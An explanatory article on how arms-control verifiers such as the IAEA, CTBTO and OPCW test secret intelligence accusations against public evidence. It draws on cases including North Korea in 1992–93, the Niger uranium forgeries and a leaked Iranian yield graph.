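# How arms-control verifiers check secret accusations against public evidence

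## Treaty verifiers, secret intelligence and public evidence

Arms-control verifiers are the bodies and government offices that judge whether states are keeping their treaty promises to limit, destroy or never acquire certain weapons. Most of the work is routine, with a state declaring what it has and inspectors going to count it. It is harder when one government accuses another of cheating but will not show the intelligence behind the accusation. Inspectors, diplomats and private analysts then have to decide how far to believe it. They can look for evidence that anyone could examine, such as commercial satellite photographs, trade records or scientific papers.

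### Who does the checking

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civil nuclear programmes are not used to make weapons. Its main authority for this comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). Safeguards are the declarations, inspections and analysis the IAEA uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use.

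That system was at first better at checking what a state had declared than at finding what it had not. A 1997 model agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors wider access to information and places so that they could also look for undeclared work. The agency's yearly conclusions still show the gap. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of those, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, while accusations of secret weapons work are usually about undeclared material.

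The Vienna-based CTBTO runs the worldwide sensor network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The planned network has 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, 11 that listen for sound travelling through the sea, and supporting laboratories (CTBTO, 2023). In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were running (CTBTO, 2026). Software and then human analysts go through the data and screen out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting.

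The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. The treaty is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including China and the United States. Until it is in force, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site and has no formal authority to confirm that a test took place, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

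Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely monitors states as they destroy their stocks and inspects chemical plants. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the OPCW verified the destruction of the entire declared American stockpile, completed at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023. American companies whose chemical work exceeds certain thresholds also file yearly declarations and admit inspectors. Despite the ban, chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 (Erath, *Time To Fund the OPCW*, 2026).

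Governments also judge compliance themselves. A prominent example is the State Department's report, which American law requires the President to submit every year. The department writes it from factual evidence supplied by the intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence has to concur. The report uses two grades of finding. A "violation" is conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a legal obligation. A "compliance concern" means that there is reason to suspect a breach, but doubt about the facts or the law has prevented a determination. According to the 2025 edition, the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the NPT in 2024, but the United States remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work.

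Two features of such a report limit its usefulness to outsiders. The government that writes it is a party to the disputes it judges and also reviews its own conduct; for 2024 it found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. In addition, some of the findings appear only in annexes classified SECRET or TOP SECRET. Critics object that readers get the verdicts with little of the evidence behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made this complaint about the 2020 edition. The problem is partly built into the format, since the evidence is often classified.

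*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes the strengths of inspectorates and intelligence agencies as complementary. Other states regard inspectorates as legitimate, so inspectors can gain access to a site and confirm or disprove an allegation there. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at detecting the first signs of a hidden programme. Investigations of hidden programmes therefore tend to start with an agency sharing what it knows. Arms-control agreements generally permit this sharing, but it remains controversial.

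### What lies behind a secret accusation

Some of this intelligence comes from national technical means, a treaty term for a state's own remote collection, such as by satellites and seismic sensors. States have long preferred to accept this monitoring rather than resist it. Under the test ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, the parties promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means, and a state may cite information it collected this way when it requests an on-site inspection.

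Other intelligence comes from intercepted phone calls and messages, defectors who describe the places where they worked, and files that agents copy or steal. Any intelligence source can mislead. Satellite images show a building and the lorries outside it but seldom what happens inside. People on an intercepted call may be boasting, or may suspect that somebody is listening. A defector who wants asylum has a reason to exaggerate. Stolen files can be the most detailed material, which makes them attractive to forge, either entirely or by adding a few false pages to real ones. When a state passes any of this to an inspectorate, it becomes third-party information, meaning information about one state supplied by another state or organisation.

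Intelligence agencies guard their sources and methods, the people and techniques that produce their intelligence. If only six officials ever had a certain memorandum, publishing it narrows their security service's search to six suspects, and the one who leaked it may go to prison or be killed. If a transcript of a tapped conversation is published, the speakers learn which line is unsafe and stop using it. A published satellite photograph reveals how much detail the camera can see and when it passed overhead, so the next delivery can arrive under cover or at another time. The damage extends beyond one dispute, because the same satellite watches other countries and the same tap may pick up other conversations. Even a careful paraphrase can expose a source or method if it contains a date and a place that few people knew.

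A government can also use secrecy to hide weak evidence. It can say it must protect its sources and methods, as governments with strong evidence do, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

### Why nobody can settle it

Verifiers have to ask outsiders to trust them. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, said in a remark quoted by the International Crisis Group that the agency "does not take any information at face value", whoever supplied it. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes a matching procedure in which the agency validates third-party information, analyses it and corroborates it with whatever else it holds. That is the right procedure, but outsiders cannot find out whether the agency followed it well in a particular case.

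The accused state has a different difficulty, because it can answer a claim about a particular building in a particular month by opening the building or producing its records, but it cannot answer a general charge of secret work. Accusers often withhold the details to protect a source. Iran took this line in the dispute over its alleged weapons work. In a passage reproduced by the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs, it told the IAEA that forwarding papers based on what it called fabricated intelligence created no obligation to respond. An innocent government might well say that, but so would a guilty one, which would also learn what to clean up if it received the details.

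Other states also have to vote. The CTBTO's Executive Council, for instance, will decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members once the treaty is in force. Many governments on such bodies have no spy satellites. If they cannot examine the evidence, they must choose between the accuser's word and the accused's, and their alliances are likely to strongly influence that choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) recounts how Moscow protested when Amano suggested, partly on the basis of member states' intelligence, that Iran had done nuclear weapons work. By then, Russian diplomats had complained for years about "intelligence-driven" safeguards.

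The importance of secret information is disputed. The IAEA says it is "a very small part" of the information the agency has, and that the great majority comes from the inspected states themselves. The article in Russia in Global Affairs says it was at the root of almost all the IAEA Board's decisions that a state had broken its safeguards obligations. These descriptions could both be accurate, because the IAEA is measuring the volume of information across some 190 states, most of which nobody accuses of anything, while its critics are counting the few cases that ended in a finding. A single file can prompt an investigation even if it is a tiny share of the agency's information.

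### Public evidence and independent corroboration

Public evidence, also called open-source information, is evidence that anyone can obtain and check, such as commercial satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and open seismic data. The IAEA uses government documents, publications by plant operators and technical literature. It also routinely uses commercial satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections.

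Commercial satellite imagery is useful in a dispute over secret intelligence because all sides can examine it. A verifier can publish a photograph bought from a commercial firm without exposing an agent, and the accused state can study it and offer another explanation. A government with no satellites can buy its own copy and ask its own analysts. Intelligence may still have told the verifier where to look, but if the result is good, it can serve as evidence without the original tip.

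Evidence released by a government is not necessarily public in this sense. When an intelligence agency declassifies a picture and adds a caption, everyone can see the picture, but outsiders cannot examine the original, check the date or find out what the agency left out. The CTBTO's sensor data fall in between. The organisation sends them to its member states, and other researchers can apply for access through a dedicated data centre, so many people can check the data, but not everyone.

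Public evidence can be hard to use and may be false. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) contrast it with the orderly accounts of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. The amount of public evidence is overwhelming and growing, it comes in many languages, and its reliability varies widely, so making it useful takes considerable effort. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper submitted to an IAEA safeguards symposium, warns that honest errors or deliberately planted falsehoods can compromise open-source analysis, including analysis of scientific literature. Anyone can check public evidence, but this helps only if someone competent does so.

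Evidence independently corroborates an accusation when its errors would not share a cause with errors in the accusation. Verifiers can test for this by asking what would have to go wrong for both to be mistaken. If a defector describes a secret laboratory and a newspaper repeats the defector's story, one lie would explain both reports. That lie would not explain a shipping record that shows unusual equipment arriving at the laboratory's address. The origin of each report therefore matters much more than the number of reports.

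### Corroborated, plausible, proved

Suppose a government, relying only on secret intelligence, accuses a neighbouring state of building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an undeclared workshop. A newspaper runs the story, quoting unnamed officials. This only repeats the accusation, and more stories like it would add no evidence. A scholar then points out that the neighbour has uranium ore, trained engineers and a powerful enemy. These facts make the accusation plausible, but they would be just as true if the workshop made something else.

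Next, a researcher finds customs records showing that the firm at that address bought high-strength steel and many vacuum pumps. The records corroborate the accusation because such purchases are more likely if it is true than if it is false, and the customs clerks who recorded them had no part in the original report. They are still far from proof, since other industries buy pumps. Evidence for one part of an accusation also should not be counted as support for parts it does not bear on. For example, a commercial image of a workshop at the stated address supports the claim that there is a building. The image may provide no evidence about what happens inside, and an accuser who was inventing the story could have picked the building from the same image.

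If inspectors swab the plant's walls and find particles of enriched uranium, the facts are nearly settled, but whether the state violated the NPT is still a legal question. The treaty protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and enrichment under safeguards can be lawful. The state would be in breach if it kept the plant out of safeguards or intended it for a weapon, and each of those has to be shown separately. This is partly why the State Department has a category called "compliance concern", which covers doubt about the law as well as the facts.

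Verifiers can just as easily err by treating an uncorroborated accusation as refuted. Refuting it requires a search that would very probably have found evidence if the accusation were true. When the United States accused China in February 2026 of secretly testing nuclear devices, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) published an interview in which China's ambassador in Vienna cited in rebuttal the CTBTO's statement that its network had detected no event consistent with a test. The CTBTO (2026) says its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The American accusation referred to yields in the hundreds of tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The lack of a detection is therefore good evidence against a large explosion but weak evidence against a small one.

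Verifiers usually test an accusation in roughly the same order. The verifier receives the intelligence, subject to any rules on sharing it, then authenticates any documents, searches public sources for relevant material, and weighs the evidence. Finally, the verifier or the accusing government publishes as much of its case as it can without revealing the source. The order can vary, since a search of public sources such as old trade journals may expose a forged letter.

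## Who may hand over secret information, and what the verifier may do with it

Any government can pass intelligence to a verifier, and the IAEA also accepts information from organisations and private individuals. Under the test ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that wants inspectors sent to a suspected site must make a formal request in its own name. But a government that gives information to the IAEA does not have to identify itself publicly while the agency questions the suspected state.

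### The IAEA's powers

The legal basis for giving the IAEA intelligence is thin. Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, members "should" make available whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". Sharing is therefore voluntary, and a state can report a rival's laboratory while keeping quiet about an ally's.

The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly about science. The next paragraph of Article VIII covers research results from projects the agency has assisted, and the one after it requires the agency to make what it receives available "in an accessible form". Read literally, that requirement would oblige the agency to circulate a spy photograph to all its members. But Article VII forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work.

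The IAEA began to debate whether it should seek intelligence at all in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed an Iraqi weapons programme that routine inspections had missed. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020) describes the debate from the point of view of two Russian diplomats in Vienna. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the agency, that it should examine information from any source, including the press and national intelligence services. He accepted that suppliers might have ulterior motives, but thought ignoring their information would be a bigger mistake. He proposed a unit of two specialists who would report directly to him and advise on what information to use.

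Western governments supported the plan. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected that the IAEA would become another Interpol, working from what national intelligence services chose to give it. In February 1992 the Board compromised. It reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional locations, and confirmed that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It did not decide on Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew about violations. The agency may therefore use intelligence, but no member has to provide any.

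The IAEA's strongest tool for following up a tip is the special inspection. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency may make a special inspection, which can reach other places, if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate for it to do its job. The clause does not limit the source of the agency's doubts, so intelligence can prompt them.

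The agency must first consult the state, and may then obtain access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, either side can take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, but the Board does not have to wait for the tribunal. Under paragraph 18 of the agreement, as published by the IAEA, the Board can decide that an action is "essential and urgent" and call upon the state to take it without delay.

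Lawyers and policy specialists disagree about whether a state may refuse a special inspection. Acton and two co-authors argued in 2009 that invoking one would make the agency's requests for access in Syria legally binding. *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, a reply on the legal blog Arms Control Law, points to the wording about the state's agreement. It also argues that an international body that "calls upon" a state to do something is urging, not commanding, so a refusal breaks no obligation.

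The wording supports the blog's position on consent, but a state that refuses inspectors can still be reported to the UN Security Council. Paragraph 19 allows the Board to do this if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, and keeping inspectors out may lead to that finding. The blog also relies on reading the agency's mandate as covering only the material a state has declared, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's 1992 decision on completeness.

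### Requests under the test ban and chemical weapons treaties

The rules in the test ban treaty are much more exact, though nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) lets any party request an on-site inspection to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place. The party must base its request on data from the CTBTO's sensor network, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. A defector's account or a stolen file is not technical information of this kind, so it presumably could not support a request by itself, but it could still help a government decide which of its seismic records to look at again.

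According to the American government's commentary on the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some states wanted the clause to exclude national technical means because they thought the few governments with the best satellites and sensors would use them in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on including them and eventually won.

Negotiators also disagreed over voting. Some wanted a "red-light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it. Others wanted a "green-light" system, in which an inspection would need the Council's approval. They settled on a green-light system that requires 30 of the Council's 51 members to vote in favour.

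The timetable is short because some traces of an underground explosion fade quickly. The Director-General must send the request to the accused state within six hours and to all the other parties within 24, and also asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, and inspectors should arrive within six days of it. The accuser and the accused may both take part in the Council's discussion, but those roles do not give them a vote on the request.

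According to the Federation of American Scientists, the request must include all the data it is based on, so the accuser would have to show its evidence to the accused and every other party within a day. A government unwilling to reveal what its satellites saw would have to base its request on something else, most likely the CTBTO's own data.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another state, whether or not that state has declared the site. Under this "red-light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Arms Control Law contrasts this with a special inspection, since a state that refuses a challenge inspection breaches the convention.

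A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, so 11 members can let it proceed by abstaining. A test ban inspection needs 30 votes in favor, so 22 members can block it by abstaining. Many governments would probably prefer to abstain when the evidence is secret and both sides are important to them, which would make a challenge inspection much easier to obtain than a test ban inspection.

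Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. One likely reason is that the accuser has to defend its intelligence to the other members and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. A government unsure of its source risks less by going to the IAEA privately.

### What happens to a tip at the IAEA

The IAEA has no fixed timetable for dealing with intelligence and does not vote on whether to pursue it. For years it published little about its procedure. Its fullest account is in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), known as GOV/2014/41. The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, wrote it because members were uneasy about "state-level" safeguards, an approach that considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of facility by facility.

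The paper does not explain how intelligence physically reaches the agency. *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, by Jenkins, quotes a partial account from two former IAEA staff members, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley. A government usually hands documents or electronic files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department. Otherwise, it gives a closed briefing in its embassy, and the agency may then have only its own notes and no file to test. According to Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, the supplier degrades photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate.

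In the next step, validation, staff with the relevant technical background assess whether the information is accurate, credible and relevant to safeguards. The Secretariat's example is a published article about converting nuclear material from one chemical form to another. Staff would ask whether the journal is reputable, whether the reported results contain technical flaws, and whether the experiments used nuclear material. They can ask the same questions about an intelligence report, but judging the source is much harder because the supplier usually will not identify it.

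The agency then compares the information with everything else it holds. A "state evaluation group" does this for each country with a safeguards agreement, using the state's declarations, the results of inspections, and open sources such as trade data and satellite images. In 2014 the agency was receiving around 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports, about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, and about 150 reports of nuclear-related purchases that suppliers had refused. Countries with little or no nuclear material supply very little information themselves, however, so outside information about them matters more and the agency has less to check it against.

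If the concern remains, the agency raises it with the state. The Secretariat promised that it would always follow up first by engaging the state directly, and reported that most cases could be resolved. The agency can ask for clarification by letter, send inspectors to a declared facility, or use the wider access under an Additional Protocol. A special inspection is the last resort. If there are credible signs of work on nuclear weapons, the agency also informs the Board.

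The 2014 paper also promised that the new approach would create no additional rights or obligations for either side. Staff would validate every piece of information before using it and analyze it thoroughly before acting on it. Only those who needed third-party information for their safeguards duties would see it, and the agency would continue to tell the Board how it was using such information. The Secretariat acknowledged that some of the third-party information it had investigated had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility.

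These commitments are sensible, but the Secretariat did not undertake to name the supplier, show the accused state the material, or say how much corroboration it needs before it acts, which are the things that state would most want to know. It gave no figures for how many tips had failed, so outsiders cannot estimate how reliable its suppliers are. The layers of review it described, by a division director, a departmental committee and a quality-assurance section, are all inside the safeguards department.

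The agency is also limited in what it can tell the supplier. Under paragraph 5 of the IAEA's standard agreement, it may not pass on to any state what it learns while applying safeguards, apart from what the Board needs to know. If inspectors visit a building because of a tip and find a bakery, the government that gave the tip is not entitled to a private report. Rauf and Kelley warn that the agency must not become a "feedback loop" for intelligence services checking their own sources. The rule cannot entirely prevent this, since a supplier can learn something from the questions the agency raises before the Board.

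### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea was the first serious test of these powers after Iraq. Its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear site, in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel and can be used in a bomb once it has been chemically separated.

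Inspectors checked the declaration using environmental sampling, which meant wiping surfaces where staff had handled plutonium, and they also sampled waste. The plutonium's age was the most revealing result. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays to americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time in years since extraction is approximately:

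t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

Plutonium extracted a year ago has an R of about 0.05, which rises to about 0.16 after three years. A single operation in 1990 should have left plutonium of one age. The agency found several ages, which pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented, so the two did not come from the same batch.

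These measurements indicated that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. Inspectors can learn from traces on a wipe when someone extracted plutonium, but little about the quantity. The undeclared amount could have been a few grams or enough for a bomb. To estimate it, the agency needed to sample the waste from the undeclared operations, but it did not know where the waste was.

American satellite photographs showed two undeclared places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and signs that North Korea had tried to disguise them. Blix asked for access in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and it objected to the agency's use of intelligence from a hostile state. Later that month the Board saw the photographs in a closed session. On 25 February it adopted a resolution without a vote, declaring access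 to the two sites "essential and urgent".

The evidence for the two parts of the accusation differed in quality. The evidence that North Korea had hidden some plutonium extraction came from the agency's own samples. The americium in those samples would have been the same even if the Americans had misread or faked every photograph. Contamination, mislabelling or a laboratory error could have made the samples misleading, but none of these would also have produced a false satellite image. However, the finding was not wholly independent of the accuser, because American government laboratories analysed some of the samples. Dividing samples among laboratories in several countries reduces that weakness.

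The samples made it likely that waste from the hidden work existed somewhere, but almost all the evidence that it was at those two sites came from the photographs. Board members could not check the pictures they were shown against pictures of their own, because commercial satellite images were much coarser at the time. This evidence was too weak to justify declaring that the sites held nuclear waste, but it was a good reason to ask for a visit, since the agency already knew that something was wrong and a few samples from the sites could have settled the matter.

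North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and reported North Korea to the Security Council. This finding required only that the agency had a well-founded question and that North Korea had kept it from finding the answer, so it did not depend on the American reading of the photographs. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but never let inspectors take samples at the two sites.

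### The complaint about "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The Board's compromise of 1992 left the handling of intelligence mostly to the Secretariat, but the argument returned two decades later. The Secretariat had begun to describe its work as "information-driven", which Russian diplomats changed to "intelligence-driven". Iran, whose case was then before the Board, made the same complaint and said it spoke for more than a hundred non-aligned countries. Hibbs writes that Russia's wider worry was that the agency could act on bad information and so give the United States and its allies cover to interfere in countries where Russia has interests.

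That worry is self-interested, but some of the criticism does not depend on who makes it. The supplier of a wrong tip faces few consequences, because its name need not appear. The accused state may never see the evidence it is supposed to rebut. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thinks it is reasonable to lack confidence in some of the material on Iran, though he does not claim that anyone has proved fabrication. He also warns that if the distrust continues, states will be less willing to accept the agency as impartial.

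Leaks make matters worse. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a document that purported to show Iranian calculations about a nuclear weapon. The AP said officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked it. Amano would not confirm or deny that the IAEA knew of the document. He had good reason to refuse, but the leak meant a government could argue its case in the newspapers with material the IAEA might still have been assessing.

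Critics have proposed two main remedies. Russia's governor at the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, told a safeguards symposium in October 2014 that the Secretariat should disclose the origin of any information it had not obtained through its own inspections and be ready to defend the information's credibility in open discussion at the Board. Maslov and Ustinov proposed a slightly softer version, which would let the Secretariat use third-party information to plan inspections or draw conclusions only if it was prepared to defend that information before member states. The second remedy, from Rauf and Kelley, would follow the test ban and chemical weapons treaties by having the accuser present its evidence to the governing body and giving the accused a chance to answer.

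Western governments rejected the Russian proposal as micromanagement. An American Assistant Secretary of State argued that Russia was trying to weaken the agency's ability to evaluate all the available information. The Secretariat replies, as Amano did, that it takes nothing at face value and reaches its own conclusions. Its record gives this some support. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine, although powerful members were relying on it. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused the agency of failing to act on files that Israel had given it, which would be unlikely if intelligence services controlled the agency.

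That reply addresses only whether the Secretariat is careful. Critics also want to know who is held responsible for a false accusation. Under the test ban treaty, a government that abuses its right to request an inspection can temporarily lose that right or have to pay for the preparations. When a tip to the IAEA turns out to be false, the agency has already asked the embarrassing questions, and the supplier may have lost nothing.

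The remedies have drawbacks too. If the Secretariat had to disclose the origin of everything it used, suppliers would probably hold back their most sensitive reports, including some true ones. The Russian diplomats' version would also prevent the agency from planning an inspection around a tip it could not discuss. That restriction looks excessive, because a visit is often the quickest way to find out that a tip is wrong. The Rauf and Kelley proposal might reduce the number of bad accusations, but it might also reduce the number of accusations overall, judging by how rarely states have been willing to use the chemical weapons procedure.

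North Korea's case would have met most of the Russian test, because the United States released the photographs to the Board and the agency had collected the samples itself. This suggests a narrower rule that might satisfy some of the critics. The agency could use a secret tip to decide what to ask and where to look, but base any finding against a state on evidence the Board could examine. The agency's stated practice of corroborating third-party information comes close to this, but the agency has not promised to show the Board the corroboration. In 2020 Maslov and Ustinov were still asking it to describe the process in detail.

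## Testing whether leaked or handed-over documents are genuine

A document is easier to test than most intelligence. An official letter has a date, an author, a stamp and usually a few figures, each of which a verifier can check, while a defector's story may be vague.

### The tests

Verifiers usually start with custody, meaning who held the file and when. During any gap in that history, someone could have added or altered pages. A seller who wants money for papers also has a reason to forge them. Custody can show whether two governments with the same file got it separately or from the same seller. Verifiers often can't complete this check because the supplier withholds the names of people who handled the file to protect its sources and methods. They also tend to receive copies, so they can't examine the original paper and ink.

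Verifiers can compare a document's form, meaning its letterhead, signature, stamps, titles and reference number, with genuine letters from the same office and period. If a ministry numbers its letters in sequence, for example, it should have issued one just before the suspect letter and one just after it. Genuine letters are seldom public and may have to come from the accused government, which can choose what to provide.

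A document's content is easier to check against the public record. The verifier looks up who held each office on the document's date, whether the department existed under the name it uses, and which laws were in force, and anyone can repeat these checks.

If the document is technical, specialists check that the units agree, the quantities are physically possible and the equations give the stated result. These checks are hard to interpret, since real scientists make mistakes and forgers can copy correct equations from textbooks.

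The strongest evidence that a document is genuine is that it contains a true fact that was not public when the verifier received the document. Suppose a file gives the address of a workshop that no public source mentions, and inspectors later find the workshop there. A forger with only public sources could hardly have guessed the address. But an intelligence service could have learned it from a satellite or a tapped phone, so the discovery does not rule out a forgery by a well-informed government.

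### The Niger uranium letters

In 2001 and 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger, a uranium producer in West Africa, had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year, which United Nations sanctions prohibited. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the affair in 2004, the February 2002 report included what the CIA described as the "verbatim text" of the agreement. This detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

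The American embassy in Niger compared that report with what it knew locally. The officials named in it closely matched the people who held those posts, but the figure for Niger's yearly uranium output, 4,000 tons, was about 1,000 tons more than the mining companies said they had produced in 2001. Analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the deal because a French-led consortium controlled the mines, and 500 tons, about a sixth of their output, would be difficult to ship unnoticed.

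The papers themselves did not reach the American government until 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave copies to the embassy in Rome and asked for help authenticating them. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for permission to publish them. A State Department analyst noticed the odd-looking stamp almost at once. CIA analysts thought they already had the text, so they did not ask for copies, but a transcript has no letterhead, signature or stamp to examine. A CIA officer apparently picked up a set at a meeting that month and filed it without passing it on.

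CIA analysts obtained the letters in mid-January 2003 and sent them for translation. On 28 January, before the translation was ready, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. According to a CIA chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, the translation did not show the errors in format and grammar that would have helped expose the forgery.

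Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, asked the United States for details on 6 January and received the letters on 4 February. His team told American diplomats in Vienna that they were forgeries on 3 March, 27 days later. The WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to review American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2005 that the IAEA recognised the forgeries "immediately". Both accounts may be right, since the worst errors would have taken an afternoon to find, but the agency also compared the letters with genuine correspondence and interviewed Iraqi officials.

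Some of the errors could be detected from public sources such as a calendar, a statute book and a list of ministers. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision as its authority. According to Leading to War, a website that sets prewar claims beside later findings, a letter dated 10 October 2000 bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The WMD Commission also lists misspelled words and wrong titles for both people and government bodies. The letterhead, stamps and remaining signatures were also wrong, but the IAEA needed real letters from Niger's government to establish that.

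ElBaradei, the Director General, told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the agency had compared the letters' form, format, contents and signatures with those of correspondence from several bodies of Niger's government (CNN, *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation*, 2003). He said the agency had concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the letters were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded. He also promised to follow up any further evidence that Iraq had tried to import nuclear material.

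The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the written version that followed in April, called the papers forgeries. It added that this did not automatically mean Iraq had never sought to import uranium. That caution was correct, because an accusation can be true even if a document supporting it is forged. The finding also did not settle other parts of the case against Iraq, such as the dispute over its purchases of aluminium tubes.

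Very little evidence for the uranium claim remained. The CIA found that its original reports came from the forged papers and recalled those reports in April. By June it no longer believed the remaining reports were enough to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

France had seemed to provide separate support. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The following March, Baute told the Americans that the French had based their assessment on the same papers. This was circular reporting, in which people receive one original report by several routes and count it as several. Asking France in November how it had obtained its evidence might have revealed this, and the French could have answered without naming an agent.

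### The Associated Press graph

The supposedly Iranian graph that the Associated Press (AP) published in November 2012 was much harder to test. The officials who leaked it would not let the AP name them or their country, so outsiders did not know who had held it. It had no date, signature or letterhead. According to the AP's story, as carried by CBS News, it had a Farsi caption about changes in output and energy during a "power pulse", and the number 5 in the title suggested it was part of a series. A diplomat said it was one of the diagrams behind the IAEA's 2011 report that Iran had been calculating nuclear explosive yields (the energy an explosion would release).

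Physicists could still test whether the graph made sense. It had two curves, one for the energy released over time and one for the power, which is the rate of release. The two are linked by

E = ∫ P(t) dt

so the area under the power curve has to equal the total energy. The energy curve gave a total of about 50 kilotons, more than three times the Hiroshima bomb. Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, two scientists at the Monterey Institute, calculated that the power should then peak at about 3 × 10⁸ kilotons per second. The graph had a peak of 1.7 × 10¹³. In their article, which Informed Comment (2012) excerpts, they called this a nearly million-fold error, though the two figures differ by a factor of about 57,000. They concluded that the graph was either "slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax".

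As labeled, the power curve implied an explosion of nearly two million kilotons, about 35 times the largest ever set off. The Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried* reports that David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, found that changing the power axis from kilotons per second to joules per 10 nanoseconds fixed the problem, giving a yield of around 50 kilotons.

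The arithmetic is easy to check. A kiloton is 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so

1 kiloton per second = 41,840 joules per 10 nanoseconds

Dividing the printed peak by 41,840 gives about 4 × 10⁸ kilotons per second, close to what Butt and Dalnoki-Veress expected. The same division reduces the two million kilotons to just under 50. A random mistake would be unlikely to put the result off by almost exactly a conversion factor, so whoever made the graph probably started with consistent numbers and put the wrong units on one axis.

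The graph's wrong unit does not identify who made it. The diplomat told the AP that the IAEA suspected Majid Shahriari, an Iranian nuclear scientist assassinated in 2010, of changing the units so that Iranian officials could understand the graph. Inter Press Service objected in a report republished by Common Dreams (2012) that nobody had explained why a wrong unit would be easier to understand than a right one. An Iranian scientist could also have mislabelled the axis by accident, as could a forger copying the output of a simple computer model.

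Butt and Dalnoki-Veress argued that scientists on a national programme would be unlikely to make the error in the graph. This is a reason to doubt that the graph came from a serious Iranian weapons team, but also that a competent intelligence service forged it. In WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*, they accepted that changing the units corrected the error, and argued that no technical analysis of the graph could show whether it was genuine.

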